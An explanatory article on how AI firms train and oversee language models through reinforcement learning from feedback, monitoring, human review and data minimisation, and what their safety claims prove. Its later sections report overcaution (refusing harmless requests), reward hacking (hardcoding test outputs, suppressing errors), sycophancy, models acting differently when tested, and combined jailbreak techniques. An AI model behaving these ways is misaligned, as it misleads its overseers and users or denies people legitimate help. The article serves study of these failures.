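# Reinforcement learning, monitoring, human oversight and data minimisation as self-regulation for large language models

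## The four measures and what it means to guarantee safety

In the artificial intelligence industry, self-regulation means the rules and safeguards that a firm sets, applies and checks itself, without a legal duty to do so. Firms that build or deploy large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, usually describe their self-regulation in terms of four technical practices. They train the model with reinforcement learning from feedback, which makes it more likely to give the kinds of answers that people, or an AI following written rules, rate higher. They run monitors, which are software, often another model, that checks a model's inputs, outputs, actions or written reasoning and raises alerts. They keep a human in the loop, which means a person must review or approve some outputs or actions before they take effect. They also practise data minimisation,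 which means collecting only the personal data needed for a stated purpose and keeping it only as long as that purpose requires. They combine this with access control, which uses software to enforce rules on who may use or copy a model or read its logs.

A firm can carry out all four measures well and still be unable to guarantee safety. Strictly, a guarantee is a statement that a specified harm cannot happen, or happens at no more than a given rate, under specified conditions. Very little of what firms publish about their safeguards meets this definition, and much of the difficulty in judging their claims comes from mistaking other kinds of statement for guarantees.

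### How a language model is built, and where each measure acts

A large language model is a program that continues text by computing which words are likely to come next, picking one, adding it to the passage and repeating. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of a sentence that breaks off after "she turned", where "right", "around" and "back" would all fit. Early in training, the model's predictions are close to random. After each prediction, the training program slightly adjusts the model's weights, the many numbers that determine its output, and over a vast amount of text the predictions become good. Since several continuations are usually plausible, the model picks among them partly by chance, so the same question can get different answers and one good answer is weak evidence that the next will be good.

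Developers build large language models in stages. OpenAI (2025) says in a privacy overview that, before pre-training, it gathers public and licensed text, leaves out sites that mainly aggregate personal data, removes duplicates, masks personal details with a purpose-built tool and converts the rest into tokens, which are numbers that stand for words or parts of words. In pre-training, the model learns to predict that text. Post-training shapes how the model answers people. It includes reinforcement learning, which uses feedback from paid trainers, employees, users whose settings allow it, and red-teamers, who attack the model to find its weaknesses. In deployment, developers put the finished model inside a product with accounts, filters and logs. Increasingly, the product also has tools that let the model act, for example by buying something or editing a file. Developers call a model that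 works this way an agent.

Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights, so its effects persist wherever the model runs. Monitoring tracks how the model is used without changing the weights, so it covers only the traffic the firm can see. Human review applies to decisions such as whether to ban an account, let an agent make a payment, or release a model. Data minimisation limits which text is used for training and, after deployment, which conversations are kept. Access control limits who can reach the model and the records.

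### What firms cite as self-governance

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which deals mainly with violence, presents the measures almost as a sequence of steps. The company trains ChatGPT to refuse requests that could meaningfully enable violence. Automated systems, including classifiers (models that sort text into categories) and blocklists, search for warning signs in what users write and do. Trained staff with limited access to user information assess what those systems flag. They can ban the user, and the company notifies the police if they see an imminent and credible risk to others.

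Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the same measures. The company cites reinforcement learning as a way to align models with its content policies, and combines automated systems with human reviews after launch. It limits which data the agent in its Chrome browser can reach and requires "human confirmation" before the agent makes payments, posts on social media or uses credentials. The user gives this confirmation, which is sensible for a purchase but differs from oversight by a trained employee, although the phrase "human oversight" covers both.

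Anthropic is unusually explicit about what is voluntary. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which calls for stronger safeguards as models become more capable, "remains our voluntary safety policy". A separate Frontier Compliance Framework is meant to satisfy legal requirements, including SB 53, a California law on the most capable models. Elsewhere, the distinction between voluntary and required measures is less clear. The GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, already requires data minimisation, so a firm with European users that presents the practice as self-governance is partly describing its compliance with the law.

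### From the White House in 2023 to the end of 2026

Firms began making such promises jointly on 21 July 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI announced commitments with the Biden administration. According to the White House fact sheet *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), they would test systems before release, partly through independent experts, protect unreleased weights against hackers and insiders, and help outsiders report flaws. They would also develop ways to mark AI-generated content, publish their systems' capabilities and limits, and prioritise research on societal risks, including privacy. The fact sheet plainly includes only one of the four measures, access control. It contains nothing specific on reinforcement learning, monitoring users' conversations or human approval of a model's actions.

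Those came in through the firms' own policies and later rounds of pledges. Anthropic published the first version of its scaling policy in September 2023, and in May 2024 a larger group of companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, launched a form on which firms report how they follow a code of conduct drawn up by the G7 governments. OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* describes the form as the first international voluntary tool of its kind, and OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* counts 25 reports in the first round. A firm can fill in the form without adding much information. Anthropic (2025) answered the opening questions, on how it classifies and identifies risks, by referring readers to its own Transparency Hub.

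The latest step is the White House accord of September 2026, under which six firms are to hire outside auditors by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By the time of the accord, the firms disagreed about how far self-regulation should go. Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026) found in *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* that Anthropic asked for a government agency with the power to block a dangerous release, Google proposed that developers certify themselves to an industry-funded body under government supervision, and Meta rejected review before release altogether.

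### Three kinds of harm

"Safe" can refer to at least three largely unrelated things. Misuse is harm that a user intends, such as when someone wants to poison a neighbour and the model explains how. Misbehaviour or error is harm that the user did not ask for, such as when the model invents a medicine dose or an agent deletes files it should not have touched. The hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, is an example of this second kind. Exposure of personal data occurs when private information reaches someone who should not have it, whether because the model repeats a passage from its training text, a thief copies stored conversations or an employee reads them without good reason.

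Research definitions do not always cover all three. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) defines a system as safe to the extent that it is unlikely to contribute to unplanned, undesirable harms, which deliberately excludes intentional harm. The paper separates safety from alignment, which it defines as the system trying to do what its developer intends. An aligned model may still fail because it lacks ability. A firm could therefore call its model safe or aligned under these definitions without claiming anything about misuse.

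| Measure | Misuse by a user | Misbehaviour or error by the model | Exposure of personal data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from feedback (acts on behaviour) | Teaches the model to refuse | Teaches better answers, as far as the raters can judge them | Teaches the model to withhold private details |
| Monitoring (acts on use) | Flags suspicious requests and accounts | Flags strange actions or reasoning | Can catch private details in an answer, but needs data to read |
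| Human review and approval (acts on decisions) | Settles bans and referrals to the police | Can stop a wrong action before it takes effect | Gives little protection, and lets more people see conversations |
| Data minimisation and access control (act on data and access) | Keep weights and restricted models from some users | Limit what an agent can reach | Main protection |

No measure in the table is strong in every column, which is the usual argument for combining them. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review for policymakers chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this defence-in-depth, meaning that developers place safeguards at several stages so that the failure of one does less damage.

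The measures can also conflict. OpenAI points out that a single message may look harmless when a pattern across several conversations does not. To see such a pattern, a firm has to keep the conversations, and anything it keeps can leak. A firm that deletes every conversation immediately keeps very little data, but it cannot check what a suspicious user wrote last week.

### An invented assistant

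To illustrate these trade-offs, suppose an assistant handles 1,000,000 conversations a day, and in 100 of them the user seeks serious harm. Both numbers are invented. The base rate, the share of conversations that are harmful, is then 0.01%, or one in 10,000.

Because the base rate is so low, the assistant's owner could truthfully announce that 99.99% of conversations involve no attempt at serious harm, even if every safeguard was switched off that day. The useful figure is how often the user got what they wanted in the 100 conversations that involve such an attempt. A small spot check would probably miss all 100. An inspector who reads 1,000 random conversations has less than a 10% chance of finding even one of them, and would need to read about 30,000 for a 95% chance.

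The figure of 100 covers only misuse. The model can make an error in any of the million conversations, and any of them may contain personal data.

Real firms publish figures that are harder to interpret than these. Anthropic reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, roughly 63,000 a day. This is evidence of a working enforcement system, but it doesn't measure how much harm was prevented. The grounds for a ban include breaking the rules on which regions the company serves, and the total doesn't indicate how many dangerous users went unnoticed.

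### Four kinds of assurance

Anwar and colleagues use "assurance" for any way of providing evidence that a system is safe or aligned. Their list ranges from scientific understanding of the system to the developer's adherence to responsible practices. This breadth is reasonable, but the items on the list support very different conclusions, so it is useful to distinguish four kinds of assurance.

A mathematical limit follows from how a system works. A bank card with a four-digit code has 10,000 possible codes, so if the machine keeps the card after three wrong guesses, a thief has at most a 3 in 10,000 chance of getting in. This limit holds only if the owner picked the code at random. For language models, a training method called differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change the resulting model. It addresses the exposure of training data. Anthropic, Google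 and OpenAI state no comparable limit on harmful answers when they describe their safeguards.

A statistical estimate comes from tests. If a factory draws 300 light bulbs at random from a large batch and all of them work, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the batch are faulty. Suppose that the owner of the invented assistant tries 300 harmful requests and the model refuses every one. Even if those requests were a random sample of what attackers will send, a 1% failure rate would remain possible, which would mean one success a day among the 100. But test questions written by staff are not a random sample of what determined attackers will send next month. Some models may also show evaluation awareness, which means recognising that they may be in a test. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, some models can now tell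 tests from real use and alter their behaviour accordingly.

Engineers who certify bridges and aircraft rely on physics as well as tests. Anwar and colleagues argue that language models lack an equivalent theory, so evaluations alone may be insufficient. Some test results also don't provide a failure rate. For example, Anthropic reports that nobody has yet found a "universal jailbreak", a single technique for getting past safeguards across many kinds of request, against its newest classifiers. This is encouraging, but how much so depends on how hard people tried to find one.

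A technical barrier makes an event impossible by one route. For example, a microwave oven with a working door switch will not run with its door open, however careless the cook. Anthropic protects its models with two-party controls, designed so that no employee can get access alone. When outside testers use its models, it applies zero data retention where eligible, a setting that prevents storage of the content. Such a barrier can support a real but narrow guarantee. If no log was kept, a thief cannot steal it, but may still find the same text on the tester's own computer.

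The weakest kind of guarantee is a promise to follow a procedure, like a restaurant's notice that staff wash their hands. Customers cannot check whether it is true, and even perfect handwashing would not guarantee a particular rate of food poisoning. Most of what firms publish is of this kind, and the wording usually shows it. OpenAI writes that it "aims" to revoke access immediately after a serious offence, and its *Clear privacy choices, with protections built in* says the company works to remove personal identifiers from training sets "wherever possible". Its "zero-tolerance policy" on violence describes how the company responds to a case it has found, but does not state how many cases it misses.

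One measure can involve more than one kind of assurance. Google's browser agent stops before a payment and waits for the user to confirm it. This is a technical barrier, so if the software works, no money moves without confirmation. Whether users read the request before confirming it depends on human behaviour, and only observing real users could show how often they do.

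## Training a model with reinforcement learning from feedback

Most people can pick the better of two answers, even if they could not have described a good answer beforehand. Reinforcement learning from feedback uses this ability. Developers collect these judgements, train a second model to predict them, and then adjust the language model to give answers that the second model scores highly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) sets out the method that most later ones modify. OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3, which had only learned to continue text, into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

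### The procedure

1. Write the behaviour rules. These cover what the model should do when, for example, a user asks about an overdose or wants to break into an account. Raters need them as instructions, and testers need them later to decide what counts as a failure. OpenAI has published its rules since 2024 as the Model Spec, and Anthropic has published a "constitution" for its models since 2023.
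2. Collect example answers. People write good answers to a varied set of prompts (the texts that users type in), and developers train the model to imitate them. Ouyang and colleagues hired 40 contractors, whom they picked with a screening test, and used about 13,000 prompts. This produces the starting model.
3. Collect comparisons. The starting model writes several answers to each prompt and raters rank them. Ranking saves effort, since six answers to one prompt yield 15 pairs. InstructGPT's raters covered 33,000 prompts.
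4. Fit a reward model, which predicts how highly raters would rate an answer. Developers often take a copy of the starting model and add a final layer that outputs a single number.
5. Optimise the model against the reward model. The model answers fresh prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores each answer, and the training program shifts the weights towards whatever scored well. Nobody rates these answers by hand. A penalty keeps the model close to the starting model.
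6. Test the result on prompts that played no part in training. Ouyang and colleagues split their data by user, so that no customer's prompts landed on both sides. Testers should look for losses too. InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on some public tests of reading and translation, and the team had to mix some of the original text-prediction training back in to recover most of the loss.
7. Repeat from the third step. The changed model makes different mistakes, and the old comparisons contain few examples of them.

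InstructGPT's results are old, but they show what the method does well. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. In tasks where the answer should use only the text supplied, InstructGPT made things up about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%). The safety gains were smaller. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs when told to be respectful, and did not improve significantly on two tests of bias. Ouyang and colleagues also noted that the model had been fitted to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their raters and researchers, rather than to "human values" in general.

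### Turning comparisons into scores

A reward model has to turn "this answer is better than that one" into numbers. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If two answers have rewards r₁ and r₂, the probability that a rater prefers the first is

P(first preferred) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

With rewards of 2 and 1, this is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. In training, developers know which answers the raters chose, and they adjust the reward model to make those choices as likely as possible. If three raters in four choose the first answer, the gap between the two rewards should settle near 1.1.

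The predicted chance that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the gap between their rewards. Rewards of 102 and 101 give 73%, as does any other pair one point apart. A reward therefore has no natural zero, and a high score does not mean that an answer is safe. A firm that reports a rising average reward has shown that its model got better at producing answers that the reward model scores highly, which is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem.

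Reward models are also less accurate than one might expect. At Peking University, Dai, Pan and colleagues trained several for *Safe RLHF* (2023) and tested them on comparisons held back from training. The helpfulness models agreed with the raters about which of two answers was better in 74% to 78% of cases. Some of the disagreement is noise in the ratings, because the raters agreed with one another only 69% of the time. The rest is model error, and reward hacking starts when optimisation exploits it.

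### What the optimisation does to a harmful answer

For a given prompt, write π_ref(y) for the probability that the starting model gives answer y, and π(y) for the probability under the model in training. The training program looks for the π that makes the following as large as possible:

average reward under π − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence measures how far the model has drifted from the reference model. It is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the model's own answers, and it equals zero only if the two models behave identically. The number β sets how heavily training penalises this drift. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on answers like those the raters saw, and without a penalty the model may end up producing only a few high-scoring answers.

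This problem has an exact solution, and the derivation takes four steps.

1. Put both terms under one average: maximise the average of r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)).
2. Divide by −β, which turns the maximum into a minimum: minimise the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − r(y)/β.
3. Since r(y)/β is the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β), move it inside: minimise the average of log[π(y) / (π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β))].
4. The terms π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) do not add up to 1, so call their sum Z and define π*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β)/Z. The quantity to minimise is now KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z. Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is smallest, at zero, when its two arguments are equal.

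The best model is therefore π*, or in short

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Training multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward, then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 100%.

Suppose the starting model, when asked for help with poisoning someone, gives real instructions 10% of the time and refuses 90% of the time, and the reward model scores the instructions 2 below the refusal. If the refusal's reward is set to zero, the instructions get a weight of 0.10 × exp(−2/β) and the refusal keeps 0.90. At β = 1 the weights are 0.0135 and 0.90, so the new probability of the harmful answer is 1.5%. At β = 0.5 they are 0.0018 and 0.90, so the probability is 0.2%.

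A smaller β improves safety only if the reward model scores the responses correctly. The table adds a case in which the reward model wrongly scores the instructions 1 point higher than the refusal, perhaps because they are well written.

| Reward of the harmful answer, relative to the refusal | Probability before | After, at β = 1 | After, at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 below | 10% | 1.5% | 0.2% |
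| 1 above | 10% | 23% | 45% |

Halving β magnifies whatever the reward model has learned, including its mistakes.

The probability does not reach zero in either row. The new probability is the starting probability multiplied by the exponential of a finite number, which is always positive. The starting probability is also positive, because language models give every possible next word a probability above zero. The penalty is what prevents complete removal. As an answer's probability shrinks, each further reduction of the same size gains the same amount of reward but adds a larger penalty than the last, so at some point above zero the added penalty outweighs the gain.

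If all 100 harmful requests a day to the invented assistant had the same odds as this one, it would give harmful instructions about three times every two days at β = 1 and once every five days at β = 0.5. An attacker who can resend the request, with a fresh draw each time, has an even chance of getting a harmful answer within about 47 tries at β = 1 and about 340 at β = 0.5. Real training only approximates the optimum, so these figures illustrate a pattern and don't predict any product's failure rate. They also apply only to this prompt. A reworded request has its own starting probabilities and rewards, and if the raters saw nothing like it, training may have done little to make the harmful answer less likely.

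### Human raters or an AI with written principles

Human rating is slow and expensive, and reading harmful text all day is unpleasant. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic instead had a model judge harm using roughly ten written principles.

Their method begins with an assistant trained only to be helpful. In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi and the assistant recommends an app. The developers then instruct the same model to criticise anything harmful or illegal in its answer and to rewrite the answer accordingly. In the rewrite, the assistant calls the hacking an invasion of privacy and advises against it. The developers repeat this process several times, each time with a randomly drawn principle, and train a model on the final versions. That model then writes pairs of answers to harmful prompts, and an AI rater answers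 a multiple-choice question about which of the two better fits a principle. The developers train the reward model on these choices and on human ratings for helpfulness, and the rest of the procedure is the same as before.

This approach makes the rules easier to change, because the firm can edit a sentence and rerun the ratings instead of hiring people to label everything again. It also makes the rules easier to inspect, since outsiders can read ten principles but can't work out what tens of thousands of ratings amount to. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to ones trained on human harm ratings, though those ratings were a modest standard to beat. Human raters had rewarded Anthropic's earlier assistant for evasive answers to harmful prompts, and it could then stay evasive for the rest of the conversation.

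Bai and colleagues acknowledge that automated rating could obscure how decisions are made, and that they chose their principles in a fairly ad hoc way. Relying on one AI rater also means that any blind spot it has affects every comparison, whereas a careless human rater affects only the comparisons they rate. A firm that uses AI ratings should have people re-rate a random sample for each kind of harm and record how often they disagree with the AI. Human ratings are the only direct evidence of what people want, which is probably why Bai and colleagues kept them for helpfulness.

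### With or without a separate reward model

The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes reliable reward models as hard to train and notes that a poor one can badly affect everything downstream. Rafailov and colleagues found a way to do without one. Their method, direct preference optimisation, reads the formula for the best model backwards:

r(y) = β · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β · log Z

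If a model is optimal for some reward, that reward can be calculated from its probabilities. Computing Z would mean adding up every possible answer, but the Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards, and Z cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The calculation above can be used to check this. At β = 1, the harmful answer went from 10% to 1.48%, a log ratio of −1.91, and the refusal went from 90% to 98.52%, a log ratio of 0.09. The difference between the log ratios is 2, the same as the difference between the original rewards.

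Developers can therefore adjust the language model directly until its implied rewards match the raters' choices. Each training step makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, with bigger steps for pairs that the model ranks the wrong way round. In tests by Rafailov and colleagues, the method matched or beat the standard one on sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue, using models of up to 6 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the method as simpler to implement and more stable to train.

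Direct preference optimisation is usually easier for a small team with a fixed set of comparisons. A separate reward model makes more sense for a firm that wants to score new answers as the model changes, reuse the scorer in tests, or let an auditor examine it separately. The choice affects safety less than one might hope, because both methods are designed to reach the same optimum, so direct preference optimisation also leaves harmful answers with a small positive probability.

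### One reward or a separate limit on harm

An answer can be both helpful and harmful. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a thorough plan follows the instruction better, but a refusal is safer. Raters who can give only one overall judgement have to decide for themselves how to weigh helpfulness against safety, and they weigh them differently.

Dai and colleagues collected separate judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, where others had collected a single preference. Crowdworkers marked each answer safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm, then ranked answers independently for helpfulness and for harmlessness. Agreement between raters was 69.0% on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference. The team trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a "cost model" on the safety data, with costs above zero for harmful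 answers and below zero for harmless ones.

They first aimed to maximise reward while keeping the cost of *every* answer at or below zero. Reinforcement learning offers no straightforward way to enforce that, so they limited the *average* cost instead. This change matters a great deal because a model can meet the average limit while still giving some high-cost answers. For example, ninety-nine answers with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of +50 average −0.49, which is within a limit of zero.

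During training, a multiplier sets how heavily cost counts against reward. It rises when the average cost is over the limit and falls when the average is under it. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights, from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights sacrificed one goal for the other, and the moderate ones still did worse than the adjustable multiplier.

After three rounds of Safe RLHF on Alpaca-7B, a small open model, the share of harmful answers on the evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. This large drop was measured only on those prompts. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, later gave a Safe RLHF model 120 jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request as something innocent, and counted 98 unsafe answers based on their own classifier's scores. They also found the Safe RLHF cost model oddly sensitive to individual words. It marked a plain refusal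 as unsafe, apparently because the refusal contained the words "dangerous and unethical".

A single reward still needs fewer resources and has fewer parts that can fail. A separate limit lets the firm set explicitly how much harm it allows and gives it a measurement to report, provided it also reports which prompts it averaged over. Researchers have since varied the scheme. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists one version that replaces the average with a high-confidence limit and another that builds the limit into direct preference optimisation. Its own method leaves the model's weights unchanged and balances reward against cost as the model generates text.

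### Teaching the model to reason over the rules

A model trained only on ratings has to infer the rules from thousands of rated answers, but developers can also teach it the text of the rules. In December 2024 OpenAI described one such method, which it calls deliberative alignment. A model answers prompts that include the relevant rules and writes out reasoning that refers to them. A grading model that can see the rules selects the good examples. The developers then remove the rules from the prompts in those examples and train the model on them, so that it learns to recall and apply the rules unaided. Finally, they train it further with reinforcement learning.

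This approach is appealing because a rule can cover a case that resembles no rated example. Bai and colleagues had already found something similar for AI raters, which judged answers considerably better when they reasoned in writing first. However, reasoning takes extra computing time for every answer, and training that affects written reasoning can make that reasoning less useful to monitors.

### What firms disclose about their training

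Firms now describe combining these methods, as in the statements from OpenAI and Google mentioned above. Anthropic also published a much longer constitution in January 2026, which explains the reasons behind its rules.

Such statements identify the method. To judge how well a firm applied it, an outsider would need at least the number of comparisons for each kind of harm, the agreement between raters, the reward model's accuracy on comparisons not used to train it, and the language model's failure rate on prompts people wrote to make it fail. A firm that trains its own models should already have all of these figures.

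### What "certified" and "provable" safety prove

Several recent papers describe this kind of training with words like "certifiable" or "provable", but their proofs cover narrower quantities than a customer would probably assume.

Pandit and colleagues replace Safe RLHF's adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only while the average cost is over its limit. They prove that if the penalty's strength is at least the largest possible reward divided by ε, the model that scores best under this rule has an average cost at most ε above the limit. The penalty for any larger excess would outweigh any extra reward. With rewards between 0 and 10 and an ε of 0.01, the strength must be at least 1,000.

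The theorem assumes that training finds the best possible model, which nobody can confirm for a large network. The team chose a moderate penalty by trial and did not calculate the largest reward, so the theorem does not strictly cover the models they tested. The cost is also only a classifier's estimate. Of the 898 answers from the new model that the classifier rated safe, human experts judged 56 unsafe.

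Above all, as Pandit and colleagues state, the limit applies to an average. Suppose the invented assistant's owner scores each harmful answer 1 and every other answer 0, and proves that the average over all conversations stays below 1%. All 100 dangerous users could get what they wanted every day, and the average would still be only 0.01%. For the limit to mean much, the owner would have to average over harmful requests alone, and the result would then depend on how well the owner had guessed what those requests look like. On the 120 jailbreak prompts, the new model gave 14 unsafe answers, far fewer than 98, but most people would not call a model with a 12% failure rate certified.

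Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, aim to keep a model within its limits throughout training, not only in its final version, because people may read the answers of intermediate versions or even deploy one. Their method adds a penalty to the objective that grows as the model approaches a limit, and it keeps each step small enough to use up at most half of the remaining margin. They prove that, with high probability, every version run during training stays within its limits, including the slightly altered versions that the method tests to decide how to update the model.

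These limits also apply to averages. The proof assumes that the starting model is already known to meet the limits, that raters' choices follow a known formula such as Bradley–Terry, and that there are known bounds on how quickly behaviour changes as the weights change. The first assumption is hard to meet, since a firm often wants the training because its starting model isn't safe enough.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on a language model with 3 billion parameters, but they froze the model and trained only eight added numbers, using simulated raters. No version went over the limit, while 43.5% of the versions produced by a rival method did. Helpfulness rose from 2.39 to 2.74 on their scale, but the rival method reached 2.94. In each of 300 rounds, 256 simulated raters judged the safety of 1,024 answers, which comes to nearly 79 million judgements to train eight numbers. No firm could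 buy that many judgements from people for an ordinary training run.

Other proofs concern how well results on the training prompts carry over to new ones. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, split the possible error into three parts. The first comes from sampling and shrinks as developers add prompts, but collecting more answers to the same prompts cannot make up for having too few prompts. The second comes from clipping, the common practice of capping extreme values in the KL penalty to keep training stable, and more data does not remove it. The third comes from the reward model, whose typical error on the rated data is multiplied by a factor that grows as the trained model moves away from those data.

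That factor can be large. Suppose an answer made up 1% of what the raters saw for some prompt, and training raises it to 50% of the model's answers. The factor is then about 5, so a typical reward error of 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, could become an error of up to 0.25 in the average reward. If the model starts giving answers that could never have occurred in the rated data, the bound no longer applies. Tang and colleagues note that developers usually cannot observe the reward model's true error from pairwise ratings. A firm can use their result to decide whether to spend more on prompts or on ratings, but not to calculate a safety figure.

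Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, prove that a trained model's shortfall from the best possible model shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of prompts, so halving the shortfall takes four times as many prompts. They assume that the true reward is available during training, that it is a simple weighted sum of known features, and that the prompts come to cover nearly all of those features as more prompts are added. Human preferences may well be more complicated than this sum, and Li and colleagues warn that anyone who applies their bounds to safety-critical uses without allowing for this could underestimate the errors.

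## Testing what the training achieved

No existing proof guarantees that a commercial model's answers are safe, so a firm that claims to have trained a safe model is relying on tests. Whether the tests support the claim depends partly on which failures the firm looked for. Training on feedback can go wrong in several well-known ways, and a test that reveals one usually misses the others.

### When people reward the wrong thing

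Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them, even when the users are wrong. It comes fairly directly from the ratings, because people tend to like answers that match their own views. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* (Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which both human raters and reward models preferred sycophantic answers to correct ones. In another experiment it cites, models did much worse at simple sums after the user claimed that 1 + 1 = 956446.

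The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI released it on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later, after users found that it praised bad ideas and encouraged them in their anger and doubts. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

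Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and relied on the evaluation and trial results. The user trial was unlikely to catch the problem because it measured approval, which the training had rewarded. User satisfaction is therefore very weak evidence of safety.

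A direct test is easy to run. The tester asks the model factual questions neutrally, repeats each one with the user asserting a wrong answer, and counts how often the model switches to that answer.

### When the model exploits the reward

Reward hacking means scoring well on the training signal without doing what its designers wanted. For example, if developers reward a model whenever its code passes a set of tests, the model can learn to write code that only returns the expected answers to those tests. Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026), in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, saw this in gpt-oss-20b, a small model whose weights OpenAI has published. It wrote fixed values into its programs to pass the tests and suppressed error messages. They report a rate of 66.7% for one type of web programming task, but not how many tasks they tested, so the figure could mean two out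 of three.

*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, connects reward hacking with Goodhart's law, the observation from economics that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In its simplest form, this effect can occur without the model deliberately exploiting the measure. Suppose a reward model's score is an answer's real quality plus an independent error, and that both follow bell curves of the same width. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then, on average, only 1 point better than average, and the other point is error. Optimisation favours the highest-scoring answers, so it accumulates answers that the reward model overrates.

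Reward hacking shows up when the reward keeps rising while new human ratings of the same answers level off or fall. In coding tasks, it shows up when a model passes the tests it can see but fails hidden ones. A firm that trains its own models can plot both the reward and the human ratings, and an auditor should ask for these plots.

Ulurmak and Kurban extend the argument to safety benchmarks, the standard sets of test prompts that firms use to compare models. A developer who repeatedly picks the version that scores best on a benchmark makes that benchmark a target, so the score can improve without anyone knowing whether the model became safer.

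### When a request looks unfamiliar

A language model learns to understand requests by training on an enormous body of text, but it learns to refuse harmful ones from a much smaller set of examples. It may therefore understand a harmful request written in an unusual form but fail to refuse it, a problem researchers call mismatched generalisation.

Shida and colleagues at Aladdin Security tested the idea on gpt-oss-20b in April 2026. The model's training had included human feedback, written reasoning about safety rules, and practice in putting the developer's instructions above the user's. The team wrote ten prompts for each of seven categories of harm, including fraud, malware and weapons. They then used up to three well-known techniques that make a harmful request look legitimate or give the model extra work.

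The one technique tested alone succeeded in one of the seven categories (14.3%). Pairs of techniques succeeded in two, three and five categories. All three together succeeded in five (71.4%), no better than the best pair.

These percentages are hard to interpret because Shida and colleagues define the success rate as the share of answers that contain harmful content, but their breakdown counts categories, and they don't say how many of a category's ten prompts had to work for it to count as a success. If the two attacks were equally effective, chance would still produce a gap as wide as one category against five, out of seven, about one time in ten. Shida and colleagues suggest that combined techniques overload the model's reasoning, but they ran no experiment that could separate this from other explanations. A result on one small model also can't establish the failure rate of a larger product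 with monitors around it.

The general conclusion is still plausible. Training on feedback makes harmful answers rarer but does not reduce their probability to zero, as the formula for the optimal model showed. A developer also cannot train a model on every way of disguising a harmful request, since even twenty known techniques give 1,140 combinations of three.

A model shows this failure when it refuses nearly everything on a published list of harmful prompts but complies when an outside tester rewords the requests, translates them or spreads them over several messages. Agents need a separate check, because a model that refuses to explain how to commit a crime may still carry out the steps when they are presented as an ordinary task. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model had the lowest refusal rate for malicious requests among the models compared as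 coding and computer-use agents. Anthropic ran those tests without the extra safeguards it applies in its products.

### When the model refuses too much

A model that refuses every request would get a perfect score on a test made up of harmful prompts. Real models refuse some harmless requests too. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues give the example of a model refusing to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, which is a routine way to stop a program. They also point out that refusing harmless requests about sensitive subjects, such as a request for a story about a trans person, can do harm by implying that nobody should discuss those subjects.

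Even a low rate of wrongful refusals matters because harmless conversations are so common. If the invented assistant wrongly refused 1% of them, it would turn away about 10,000 people a day to guard against 100.

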